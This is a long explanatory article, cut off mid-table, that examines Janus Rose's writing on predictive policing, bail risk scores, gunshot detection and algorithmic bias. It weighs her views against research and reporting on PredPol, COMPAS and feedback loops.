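# Janus Rose on predictive policing, risk scores and algorithmic bias

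## Who is Janus Rose, and what has she written about policing algorithms?

Janus Rose is a writer, researcher and educator in New York City who covers technology, privacy and human rights. She was a senior editor at Motherboard, Vice's technology and science publication. Motherboard reported extensively on the software that American police and courts use, but other people wrote most of the best-known pieces. The only article about police algorithms that is certainly hers is "Algorithms Are Automating Fascism. Here's How We Fight Back," in which she connects facial recognition and crime forecasting to wider abuses of state power.

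Rose approaches the subject from the side of the people under surveillance. Aftermath, a worker-owned site about video games, describes her theme on its *Janus Rose* page as the effect of information technology on "resistance movements and marginalized communities," and lists work for The New Yorker, Dazed, The Intercept and the Village Voice. She also held a technology residency at Pioneer Works, an arts and science center in Brooklyn. Pioneer Works' *Janus Rose* profile describes her as studying how machine learning, or software that picks up patterns from data, affects activists and marginalized communities. People in these groups mostly encounter police software as its targets and seldom have a say in whether a city buys it.

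### What the tools take in and put out

Robson (2024) writes that more than 3,000 US jurisdictions use some kind of predictive technology in criminal justice, for decisions ranging from where to send officers to who can get parole. The term covers products that work in quite different ways.

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen (place-based) or who will be involved (person-based). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, notes that both kinds draw mainly on past policing data. PredPol, a well-known place-based product, uses reports of crimes such as car break-ins, made by 911 callers or by officers who see them happen. The algorithm then maps where and when it rates that type of crime most likely. According to the account in Numlock News, the department sends a patrol to the spot, hoping to deter offenders or catch them in the act.

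According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020), some person-based tools let officers list people at high risk of committing a crime or becoming the victim of one. IBM, Microsoft, Palantir and some police departments have developed forecasting tools. Vendors have also marketed the technology as a remedy for prejudice. In June 2020, after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, PredPol's marketing manager Emmy Rey wrote that the company stood for "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability."

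A risk-assessment tool is a formula that scores a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court, and officials use the score in decisions on bail, sentencing or parole. To build one for bail hearings, analysts use a statistical program to search a large body of old court data for facts about defendants that correlated with rearrest or a missed hearing. Each jurisdiction then decides which factors should weigh most, according to The Intercept (2020), and the formula sorts people into low, moderate and high risk. In most places a judge sees the result before deciding on release. Defendants with low scores may be released, while those with high scores may be jailed or given an expensive bail, according to Human Rights Watch's *What is pretrial incarceration and what are its negative impacts?* Some tools also use the score to recommend release conditions, which the judge can reject.

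Suppose that police rearrested 30 of 100 past defendants who each had two earlier arrests. A formula that used only the number of earlier arrests would give a new defendant with two a risk of 30 percent. The judge would then be using a group's rearrest rate to decide about one person. The rate also counts rearrests rather than crimes, so it misses people who offend without getting caught and includes people whom police arrest by mistake.

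Courts wanted such scores partly because of what they think bail is for. Wenzelburger and Yeung (2025), in *Smart Justice?*, connect the rise of pretrial tools with a move away from retribution and toward preventing crime. The Intercept noted that a score also looks more scientific than a judge's discretion and helps quiet critics who say that ending cash bail lets dangerous people out. The scores don't always work against defendants. Robson looks at detention hearings in New Jersey, where legal advocates who oppose the system find ways to use it to help their clients.

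Gunshot detection systems use networks of microphones and software to classify loud sounds as gunfire, locate them and alert police. They do not make forecasts. The main American product is ShotSpotter, which the Delaware Superior Court described in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) using the company's own account. According to that account, when sensors pick up a loud, sudden noise, software filters out sounds that are probably fireworks or helicopters. Human reviewers then listen to the remaining clips and judge whether each one is gunfire. Police typically get coordinates and a street address within 45 to 60 seconds.

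The location comes from timing. Sound travels through air at roughly 340 meters per second, so if a bang reaches one microphone half a second before it reaches another, the source was about 170 meters closer to the first. That narrows the source to a curve on the map. A third microphone gives another curve, and the gun should be near the point where the curves cross. Echoes off buildings make this harder.

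Police want the alerts mainly for speed. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Police Technology* page lists finding the scene sooner and getting medical help to victims, and says the sensors can also help determine how many people were shooting. ShotSpotter also sells prosecutors and defense lawyers detailed reports on the recordings and expert testimony for use in court. Its analysts spend hours on these reports, compared with less than a minute on a live alert, and they sometimes arrive at a different number of shots or a different location. A lawsuit against Vice concerned whether such changes are careful review or tampering.

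Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, whether they come from its data, design or use. Critics most often point to the data. Stanford Rewired's *Encoded Bias* traces bias in risk scores to a history of profiling and mass incarceration that is still present in the records. If people in two neighborhoods sell drugs at the same rate, but police patrol one twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there, software that learns from the arrests will rate that neighborhood as twice as dangerous, even if no one who wrote the code intended it.

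One example of design is a jurisdiction's decision to give old arrests heavy weight in a bail score. Use covers what people do with the product afterward. A judge may follow a high score for one defendant and ignore it for another. A city may install its microphones only in some neighborhoods, so residents there get more police visits even if the software is equally accurate everywhere. A difference between groups does not by itself prove that the treatment is unfair, and much of the dispute over these tools is about which differences should count.

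### The article that is certainly hers

*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarizes "Algorithms Are Automating Fascism" and credits it to Rose, so the article appeared no later than that month. According to the summary, she wrote about a person whose home police besieged after using facial recognition on the person's social media accounts. She also mentioned a proposed federal rule that told shelters to turn away trans women based on features such as facial hair or an Adam's apple. The rule as summarized involves no computer, but she presumably included it because it has officials sort people by how their faces look, as facial recognition software does.

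Her example from predictive policing is White Collar Crime Risk Zones, a parody map that the artist Sam Lavigne made with Brian Clifton and Francis Tseng in 2017. It forecasts financial crime instead of burglary or car theft. Place-based forecasting normally sends officers to poor and minority neighborhoods, but when the same kind of program uses records of financial misconduct, the danger zones move to wherever the banks and brokerages are. The parody shows that a crime forecast depends on which crimes somebody chose to include before doing any mathematics. It doesn't show how accurate PredPol or any other working product is, and a police chief could fairly object that patrol cars are no use against accounting fraud.

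According to its title, the article offers a way to fight back, and the digest mentions masks and makeup patterns that confuse facial recognition. These might help someone at a particular protest, but they don't affect risk scores or patrol maps, which don't depend on images of faces.

Vice's *Janus Rose* page gives her title as senior editor at Motherboard. Vice lists twelve later articles under her name, published between October 2023 and February 2024, one of them written with Jordan Pearson. None deals with an algorithm that police or courts use. Several are about AI: deepfake nudes of Taylor Swift, child sexual abuse material in a major training dataset, and a chatbot that telephoned voters in Pennsylvania for a congressional candidate. The closest to policing is a story on Canada's plan to ban the Flipper Zero, a pocket hacking device that the government blamed for car thefts.

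Two other articles from Vice's Motherboard relate closely to the argument that people associate with Rose, but her authorship is unconfirmed. *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch* reviews a documentary on algorithmic bias, and *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime* reports on software that supposedly recognizes future criminals by their faces.

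### Who wrote the rest of Motherboard's coverage

Caroline Haskins did Motherboard's reporting on PredPol in February 2019. She used public records requests to show that many more police departments had tried the software than previously reported, and followed up with academics who thought its method was flawed. Vice's *Predictive Policing* page lists those stories with others on Hartford, Canadian police forces and a New York City bill to study bias in the city's own algorithms, so the site covered the subject over a long period and with more than one writer.

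Todd Feathers wrote the ShotSpotter investigations. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance, credits him with the July 19, 2021 article on how the alerts send armed police into Black neighborhoods. Vice published "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI" a week later, and ShotSpotter sued it for defamation over the story. In its complaint, the company names Feathers as the author and also objects to tweets by Jason Koebler, then Motherboard's editor-in-chief. Vice's *shotspotter* page lists other headlines about the technology, including one on Chicago police using alerts to justify stop-and-frisks. Rose is not known to have written any article on gunshot detection.

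"Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished" is a guest opinion article by the Los Angeles organizers Hamid Khan and Pete White. They attack local surveillance oversight laws, which make police disclose their surveillance tools and, in many versions, get elected officials' approval for them. The American Civil Liberties Union promotes such laws as a restraint on police, but Khan and White think the laws end up strengthening police surveillance. They are writing for themselves, not for Motherboard or Rose.

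Two pieces from 2021 are harder to assign. Vice's *NYPD’s Sprawling Facial Recognition System Now Has More Than 15,000 Cameras* reports a count that Amnesty International volunteers made using Google Street View. They found 3,590 cameras in Manhattan, 8,220 in Brooklyn and 3,470 in the Bronx, with the densest clusters apparently in mainly Black and brown neighborhoods. The headline slightly overstates the size of the police system, because the total includes privately owned cameras. The count does show how much footage police might be able to run through facial recognition, and the department had done more than 22,000 such searches in three years. The article is about surveillance rather than forecasting, but it raises the same question of which neighborhoods get watched.

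The other piece, "This Florida Sheriff Is Spying on People to 'Predict' Crime Now," is about person-based predictive policing. According to the one-sentence summary on Vice's *Police surveillance* page, a separate program tracked children's grades and attendance to predict whether they would "fall into a life of crime." School records are very different from the crime reports PredPol uses, and a child can be flagged without having broken any law. It is unconfirmed who wrote either article, so neither is counted here as Rose's work.

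### Her writing since Motherboard

Rose now writes for 404 Media, a technology site that Koebler and three other former Motherboard journalists founded in 2023. Her page there lists nine articles from 2025 and 2026. Many are about getting away from large technology companies, for example by keeping one's own media library, going back to cassettes, or reading a queer zine over an internet protocol older than the web. Others cover deepfakes of K-pop idols and a New York party where trans people learned to make themselves harder to find online. None is about predictive policing, risk scores or gunshot detection.

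"You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism" is the closest in spirit to her earlier article. It argues that authoritarians and technology executives both gain when people scroll instead of organizing. Her two essays for Aftermath, one of them about what people can learn about militant resistance from the video game Final Fantasy VII, are also political and don't discuss police software either. Sam Lavigne appears again at 404 Media, this time as the maker of Slow LLM, a web tool that slows AI chatbots so much that people may ask why they depend on them.

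## What does Rose argue about bias and the label "AI"?

Rose argues that a society that favors some people will build technology that favors them too. In her view, algorithmic bias is often more than a malfunction, and a program that harms everyone else may be working as its makers intended. She does not seem to have argued that the label "AI" itself disguises old prejudice. That claim comes from a June 2020 open letter, which more than 1,000 researchers signed and Motherboard reported on.

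The safest source for Rose's own view is *I'm a trans woman*, an essay for the magazine Dazed. It probably dates from late 2018, since she treats a leaked government memo from that autumn as recent news. She defines algorithms as "assertions about how the world should work, implemented through code." Her main example is gender recognition, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Its makers assume from the start that there are two genders and that a person's appearance determines which one they are. The program can only give answers that fit those assumptions, and more training photos won't fix this because the mistake is in the categories.

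Rose describes an advertising screen at a pizza restaurant in Oslo that crashed in 2017, revealing that it sorted people by gender and showed men an ad for pizza and women an ad for salad. That is more silly than dangerous, but she worries about the same sorting when it controls access to health care, financial help or bathrooms. She also objects to a project at the University of North Carolina at Wilmington, where researchers took trans people's videos from YouTube without permission and trained software to match faces from before and after hormone treatment. The professor in charge imagined a terrorist taking hormones to get past a border camera. Rose found it ludicrous that anyone would go through years of treatment for that.

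Rose makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that algorithms can hurt vulnerable people whatever their creators intended, and showing who gets hurt is enough to prove it. The second is that some algorithms are "operating exactly as intended." To prove that about a police department, a critic would need evidence of intent, such as a memo or a record of officials learning about a harm and carrying on anyway. The Wilmington project fits the first claim better, since Rose herself thinks the researchers would have understood the problem if they had talked to any trans people.

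### The review of *Coded Bias*

Motherboard published a more radical version of the argument in April 2021, when Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* came to Netflix. The film follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who found that facial recognition systems worked badly on darker-skinned faces and founded the Algorithmic Justice League in response. The reasoning in the Motherboard piece resembles Rose's, but her authorship is unconfirmed, and many other critics were making similar arguments at the time.

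In Vice's *‘Coded Bias’ Is the Most Important Film About AI You Can Watch Today*, Rose argues that bias is better understood as "computationally-imposed ideology" than as a slip that engineers will eventually correct. Rose writes that powerful people often have old and bad ideas, including racist pseudoscience, and use "computers and math as a smokescreen to avoid accountability." In Rose's view, this works because most people can't argue with a computer's answer. Rose also includes mathematician Cathy O'Neil's point in the film about the unequal power of those who write code and those who have to live under it.

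If that is right, repairing one program doesn't solve the problem, because the institution that wanted it still has the same aims and can buy another. So the reviewer is disappointed by the film's ending, in which Buolamwini and others testify to Congress. The reviewer doubts that a hearing will lead to justice, since Congress has scolded technology executives for years to little effect. The reviewer also cites Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who appears in the film. She lost her job in 2020 after co-writing a paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. Google has maintained that she resigned. The reviewer concludes from this that companies won't tolerate criticism of the products they depend on, and that the institutions themselves have to go.

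The last step is the weakest. An institution that can replace one bad tool with another won't necessarily do so, and the film's own stories offer support for both sides. In one, a celebrated teacher was fired over a low score from a rating program. Throwing out the program would leave a school district that still wants to judge teachers by numbers, as the reviewer would expect, but it would also save the next teacher's job. In another, tenants in Brooklyn fought their landlord over facial recognition in their building. The landlord gave up the plan in 2019, so the tenants stopped the tool without first having to abolish the institution behind it.

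### The paper about criminal faces

The reviewer had reason to mention racist pseudoscience. A year earlier, researchers at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania had announced a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing." A deep neural network is a program that learns patterns from large numbers of examples. This one could supposedly predict from only a picture of someone's face whether they would commit a crime, with "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias." The journalist Karen Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms* that the publisher Springer Nature was apparently going to include the paper in a book series on computational science.

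The Coalition for Critical Technology answered with an open letter to the publisher, Springer. Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* describes the group as scientists and technicians who oppose the carceral state, meaning a society's heavy reliance on police and prisons. According to early reports, more than 1,000 people signed, including some from Harvard, MIT, Google and Microsoft. Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality* put the number at about 1,700. The signatories asked Springer to withdraw the paper, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, promise not to publish such work again, and admit its past role in encouraging such research.

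Their main argument is that such a program learns what people with a criminal record look like. To train it, researchers need faces labeled "criminal" or "not criminal," and those labels have to come from arrest and conviction records. Like the rearrest counts behind bail scores, these records miss everyone who was never caught. As Vice quotes the letter, the data "reflect who police choose to arrest, how judges choose to rule," and who gets a longer sentence.

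This also undermines the claim of "no racial bias." Suppose 10 in every 100 people in each of two groups commit a crime, but police catch six of them in one group and three in the other. A program that identified exactly the people with records would be 100 percent accurate in both groups. The test would show no bias, yet the program would label twice as many people criminal in the first group as in the second. A test that uses the same records as the training can't detect what is wrong with those records.

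Even a program that is 80 percent accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 will commit a crime, and the program is right about 80 percent of them and 80 percent of everyone else, it flags 40 people who will commit a crime and 190 who won't commit one. Fewer than one in five of the flags would be correct. The Harrisburg team may have meant something else by accuracy, but outsiders had only the figure from the announcement.

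An earlier study shows how a program like this can seem to work. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported that software could tell criminals from other Chinese men with about 90 percent accuracy. The criminals' photographs came from police, and the others came from the internet. Critics pointed out that the men in the internet photographs seemed to be smiling slightly more and that many wore white collars, so the software may have been picking up on clothing and expressions. Rose almost certainly has this study in mind when she writes in Dazed about researchers in China who claimed to detect criminals by their faces. She calls the method a feedback loop, though a strict feedback loop would also require police to act on the predictions and produce new records.

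Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organizers, told Motherboard in a statement that there was "simply no way" to predict criminality without racial bias, because criminal justice data is "inherently racist." That goes further than the argument about records supports, because the distortion surely varies by type of crime. Police have a lot of choice about whom to stop for drugs and much less about whether to record a murder. This variation hardly matters for the face program, since nobody has shown that faces reveal future crimes.

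Springer Nature then confirmed to Motherboard that it had rejected the paper. The publisher said the series editor made the decision on June 16, about a week before the letter came out, so the letter probably didn't cause the rejection. But it did make it harder for another publisher to publish the paper unnoticed.

### Is "AI" a disguise?

The letter's writers bring in the label "AI", writing that ideas like criminal faces keep coming back after researchers debunk them, "under the guise of cutting-edge techno-reforms, such as 'artificial intelligence.'" According to IFLScience's *Over 1000 Experts Call Out Racially Biased AI Designed to Predict Crime*, they saw the new research as a continuation of phrenology, which claimed to read character from skull shape and which Europeans used to justify racism.

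Rose makes half of this argument under her own name. She too writes that research linking faces to crime revives a discredited science, which she identifies as physiognomy, the reading of character from facial features. But she blames the assumptions in the program, and doesn't claim that people accept it because it is called AI. She comes closer to that claim in Vice's *Major Tech Investor Calls Architect of Fascism a ‘Saint’ in Unhinged Manifesto*, an October 2023 article on the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology. She sums up the manifesto's remedy for capitalism's problems as more capitalism, led by unrestrained AI development. She criticizes what powerful people want to do in the name of AI, but doesn't discuss police or call the term itself a trick.

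Bender (2026) also makes this point about the term. She traces "artificial intelligence" to a funding proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and says it was a marketing term even then. They needed a name that would cover varied problems and appeal to a funder. This history explains how a label can make unrelated things look like one impressive technology, but it doesn't show whether a particular product works.

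The promise of a neutral answer, as in PredPol's marketing, also probably does more than the word "AI" to persuade officials to use police and court software. Many bail scores are short sums that a clerk could do by hand. An unsigned copy of Vice's *Police and Big Tech Are Partners in Crime* criticizes technology companies for earning billions from police by presenting surveillance and data analysis as unbiased. If "AI" became an embarrassing word, a vendor could switch to "data-driven" and make the same promise. The reviewer's phrase about computers and math as a smokescreen covers this better than the letter's phrase about AI.

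Birhane and Andrews (2024) are more hopeful. In *The reanimation of pseudoscience and its ethical repercussions*, they use the return of physiognomy as a case study to argue that the bad science and the social harm often have the same causes, and that the same measures can deal with both. A reviewer who asks where the labels came from and what the software really measures would stop a face-and-crime paper without settling whether its authors were racist.

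### Would people predict any better?

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), law professor Sandra Mayson argues that all prediction uses the past to guess the future. Where the past is racially unequal, the prediction will carry the inequality forward, whether a formula or a person makes it. A judge who has spent twenty years watching defendants without stable housing miss their court dates will expect the next one to do the same. This complicates the case for getting rid of the software, because that judge would still have to decide who stays in jail.

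Mayson agrees with Rose that the problem lies deeper than the code, but she sees the computer's role almost the opposite way. Rose, reviewing *Coded Bias*, sees algorithms as a way to hide discrimination, while Mayson thinks they expose inequality that already existed in human judgment. A formula gives the same answer every time, and researchers can run thousands of old cases through it and compare groups, which they can't do with a judge's hunch. Both views can be right, depending on who can examine the algorithm. A score can hide discrimination very well when a vendor keeps its workings secret.

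Mayson still wants courts to change how they use the tools. She argues that they should decide more carefully which risks matter. If they can't measure a risk without racial distortion, they shouldn't detain anyone because of it. If they can, they should try support before restraint. For example, a defendant who is likely to miss court might get a reminder and a ride. A high score would then do much less harm, even though the prediction is the same.

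People who favor auditing also argue that if researchers can measure a bias, they can press the maker to reduce it. Buolamwini's own work is the best example. In 2018 she and Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing gender from faces and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the programs again, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from about 21 percent to under 2 percent. Public embarrassment apparently led to this improvement in about a year, though the *Coded Bias* reviewer doubts that fixes can achieve such results.

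But the programs in that test were guessing gender, which Rose thinks software shouldn't do. The audit succeeded by its own standard, but it made the programs better at a task she considers illegitimate. Similarly, face recognition that works equally well on everyone is fairer in one sense, but it also helps police track protesters more effectively. An audit can find unequal errors, but whether anyone should be doing the task is a political question, and Rose has a point here that greater accuracy doesn't address.

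Publishing the code has similar limits. Ciston, Mann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* that critics have tended to discuss this software in the abstract, and they propose reading the code itself. Doing so would show which crimes a forecast counts and how much weight it gives old arrests, but not which crimes the police never recorded.

### Regulate it or abolish it

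Khan and White's guest article from early 2021 is the most direct attack on regulation in Motherboard. By then, 15 cities had some form of surveillance oversight law. The two organizers argue that police can describe their tools in the most flattering terms because they write the disclosures, and that the hearings that follow favor approval. When the Los Angeles police asked for comments on a facial recognition proposal, more than 98 percent of respondents opposed it, and the department went ahead. In New York, the police responded to a new disclosure law by reporting that their own surveillance was harmless.

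Their deeper objection is that a fair procedure can't justify a wrong practice. Most white Americans once approved of segregation, they point out, so a vote in favor of surveillance wouldn't make it right for the people being watched. They also note that reformers once promoted predictive policing as the efficient and fair alternative. They want communities to organize and dismantle these systems, and credit their own groups with forcing the Los Angeles police to drop two early prediction programs.

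The case for oversight laws starts with the fact that police can acquire a tool through a grant or a free trial without elected officials hearing about it. A council can't refuse a tool it doesn't know exists, so the American Civil Liberties Union's model law requires both disclosure and approval. New York's law didn't let the city council veto tools, which makes it poor evidence against laws that do. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance shows that oversight and prohibition can go together, since it required approval for surveillance tools and banned city departments from using facial recognition. Khan and White's own examples also depend on disclosure, because a law had forced the New York police to publish the reports they attack.

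That doesn't answer their moral objection. If a tool is unacceptable however people vote on it, a council's approval only makes it harder to remove. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often councils reject a tool, and partly about whether police surveillance can ever be legitimate. Better data on council votes would mostly help with the factual disagreement.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, tries to avoid this problem with a "tyrant test." In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021), he asks lawmakers to assume that a tyrant will one day control the system they are about to approve. They then can't rely on today's police chief promising to behave well, and must ask whether anyone outside the department could stop the abuse. For that, Ferguson looks to traditional defenses against tyranny, such as divided power and rights that people can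 enforce in court. Police could keep some tools under this test, which Khan and White would reject, but it is much harder to pass than a public hearing.

It also covers systems that local laws tend to miss. Just Tech's *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* describes homes, cars and personal devices becoming digital trackers, with police and prosecutors beginning to use the data. A city council can vote on a camera network that the police want to buy, but not on a resident's doorbell or car.

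Rose doesn't seem to have taken a public position on oversight laws, and her signed work doesn't clearly make her an abolitionist. Her Dazed essay ends with a call to reject an unjust world and build one "with technology that works for everyone," which leaves room for some algorithms. She is closer to Khan and White on how change happens. In her 2025 essay for 404 Media, *You Can't Post Your Way Out of Fascism*, she calls posting about politics a coping mechanism at best, and points instead to neighbors who keep watch for immigration raids and hand out food and winter clothes. She writes that people can reach a point of "having enough information." She is talking about social media, but an oversight law that produces only reports would have the same problem.

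One of Rose's examples supports the reformers' case better than her own. She notes that Moms for Liberty, a conservative group whose aims she detests, won power "one public school board and small town at a time." The same approach could work with the city councils that vote on police technology.

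## Does the evidence on crime forecasts and risk scores support her?

The evidence supports Rose's view that crime forecasts and risk scores reproduce old inequalities. It doesn't show that these tools are generally worse than the officers and judges who would otherwise decide. PredPol's maps sent police mostly to poorer Black and Latino neighborhoods, but police were already making many arrests there. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, wrongly labeled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as white defendants, yet a high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups.

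### How a feedback loop works

In a feedback loop, police follow predictions, and the records they produce shape the next predictions. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with the same amount of crime. Police used to patrol North more, so the files hold 600 crimes from North and 400 from South. The city has 100 patrols a month, and each has an even chance of discovering a crime. If software divides the patrols according to the records, 60 go north and find 30 crimes, while 40 go south and find 20. The new records also split 60 to 40, so they seem to confirm the forecast, and collecting more data this way won't reveal that the districts have equal crime.

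The result is worse if every patrol goes to the top district. North then gains 50 records a month and South gains none. After a year North has 75 percent of all records, and after five years it has 90 percent, although crime hasn't changed in either district.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols as draws from an urn of colored balls. The color drawn decides which district an officer visits, and discovering a crime there adds another ball of that color. If the districts have equal crime, the long-run split of visits depends on the starting balls and luck, so 60 to 40 is only the average outcome. If crime is slightly unequal, and officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, they eventually go only to the second. Each visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball,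 which makes the next visit there more likely too.

Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the model's formula, if reported and discovered crimes count equally, the 11 percent district ends up with about 53.6 percent of patrols, slightly more than its true share of the crime, 52.4 percent. But this assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally often.

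Ensign and colleagues also propose fixing this by discarding a larger share of the discovered crimes from places that police visit more. In the example above, the city would keep 40 percent of North's 30 new records and 60 percent of South's 20, leaving 12 from each. To do this, a department has to know which records came from its own patrols. Plainfield, New Jersey, a PredPol customer, released crime reports that didn't include that information.

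### What PredPol did

PredPol's formula comes from earthquake research. Each box on the map has a background risk based on the past year's crime, and every new crime raises that risk for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. In *Academics Confirm Major Predictive Policing Algorithm is Fundamentally Flawed*, Haskins (2019) asked researchers whether this works. The statistician Kristian Lum told her that, in the data she had examined, the formula did little more than a moving average. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the urn study, pointed out that seismographs pick up earthquakes everywhere, while police learn about only some crimes. PredPol didn't respond to Haskins's request for comment.

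Lum had tested the formula with William Isaac in 2016, using drug arrests in Oakland. In their simulation, it targeted people of color about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was about the same. That is a serious warning about forecasts based on drug arrests, but PredPol advised its customers not to forecast drug crime. The Markup later found four municipalities doing so. Haskins describes the software as averaging past arrests, but it used crime reports, many of them from victims, so the loop should be weaker for burglary than for drugs.

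That discovery came from a much larger investigation in 2021. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found PredPol's reports on an unsecured server and analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 law enforcement agencies. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict crime there, and poorer areas also got more predictions than richer ones. In Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for the area around a low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

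Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data incomplete and partly erroneous, but the company didn't dispute that the reports were authentic. He said the software mirrored reported crime and helped protect the neighborhoods most at risk. He also argued that the data was unbiased because victims report burglaries and car thefts themselves. However, federal surveys have found that people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Even a difference that small could help explain the larger gap in Elgin, because PredPol marked only the highest-ranked boxes, so small differences in records could become large differences in predictions. Real differences in crime could also explain part of the gap, but The Markup had no measure of crime independent of police reports.

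PredPol's founders calculated in a 2018 paper that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods in Indianapolis up to 400 percent more than white ones. They devised a version that spread predictions more evenly, but it matched later crime reports less well. The company didn't change its software or give customers the study. MacDonald said the study was independent academic work and argued that changing the software would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. Of everything in the PredPol story, the company's decision to keep the product as it was comes closest to Rose's idea of an algorithm working as intended, because the founders already knew about the disparity, but it doesn't show that they wanted it.

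The predictions may not have changed policing much. In the 11 cities that supplied arrest records, places with many predictions tended to have high arrest rates already, and those rates were about the same on days with and without a prediction. An activist in Birmingham, Alabama, told The Markup that the software gave police a reason to keep doing what they were already doing. That fits Rose's argument well, but it also means the software probably didn't cause most of the unequal policing where it was used.

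### How often the forecasts came true

In 2023 reporters checked the Plainfield forecasts of the company, which had by then renamed itself Geolitica. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions matched a later reported crime in type, place and time, a success rate below half a percent. For burglary the rate was 0.1 percent.

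This figure makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield got 80 predictions a day but had 336 reports of the relevant crimes in about ten months, or roughly one a day. Even if the software had foreseen every crime, with one prediction for each, only about 1.4 percent of the predictions would have come true. The share of the 336 crimes it anticipated is a more useful measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) puts that at 34 crimes, or 10 percent, and calls the performance slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Geolitica didn't respond to the findings.

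Plainfield is one small city, and its officers said they never used the software to direct patrols. That makes it a good place to check the forecasts' accuracy, because patrols weren't deterring the predicted crimes. But it can't show whether following the forecasts would have prevented crime.

### The Los Angeles trials

The best evidence for PredPol comes from trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013, reported in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015). Every day, the algorithm and a police analyst each marked small boxes on a map to predict where crime would occur. Officers got one of the two maps at random and didn't know there were two kinds. To measure accuracy in one division, the researchers checked each kind of map on days when officers had the other. The algorithm's boxes contained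 4.7 percent of the crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 percent. Random boxes would have contained about 1 percent.

The researchers also estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week than with no directed patrol, a 7.4 percent reduction. The estimated effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, mistakenly describes the 7.4 percent reduction as a gain over the analysts' maps.

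Another difficulty is that officers visited the boxes in their free time, and they have less of it on days with a lot of crime. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime may exist because crime left less time for patrol. That problem affects both kinds of map, so it doesn't explain why the algorithm did better, but the difference between the two was too uncertain to rule out chance. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, two of the researchers, also co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

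Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, re-examined the same trials for racial bias. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when police used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analyst's. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes, but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

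This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests much more unequal than ordinary police planning did. But if ordinary planning was already discriminatory, an algorithm that reproduced the discrimination would produce the same result. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest.

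In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where PredPol's settings changed in November 2019. The software kept calculating the old boxes but officers no longer saw them, so she could compare similar places with and without extra police attention. With the extra attention, serious crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, but the racial gap in arrests grew for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. The gap for violent crime grew because arrests of white people fell, while for traffic there were signs that police arrested more Black people. Jabri's study fits Rose's argument better than the Los Angeles trials do, but it also suggests that abandoning the forecasts could lead to more crime.

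### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, brought risk scores to wide public attention. The reporters obtained COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. The false positive rate, meaning the share of people who didn't reoffend but had been labeled higher risk, was 44.9 percent for Black defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been labeled lower risk (47.7 percent, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders).

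Northpointe, which made COMPAS and later became Equivant, reanalyzed the data. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company judged fairness by predictive value, the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend, which was about the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended the investigation but conceded an error in the records of four people out of 10,985, which didn't change the results.

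Both sides can be right. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people and a tool that catches 70 percent of the reoffenders in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
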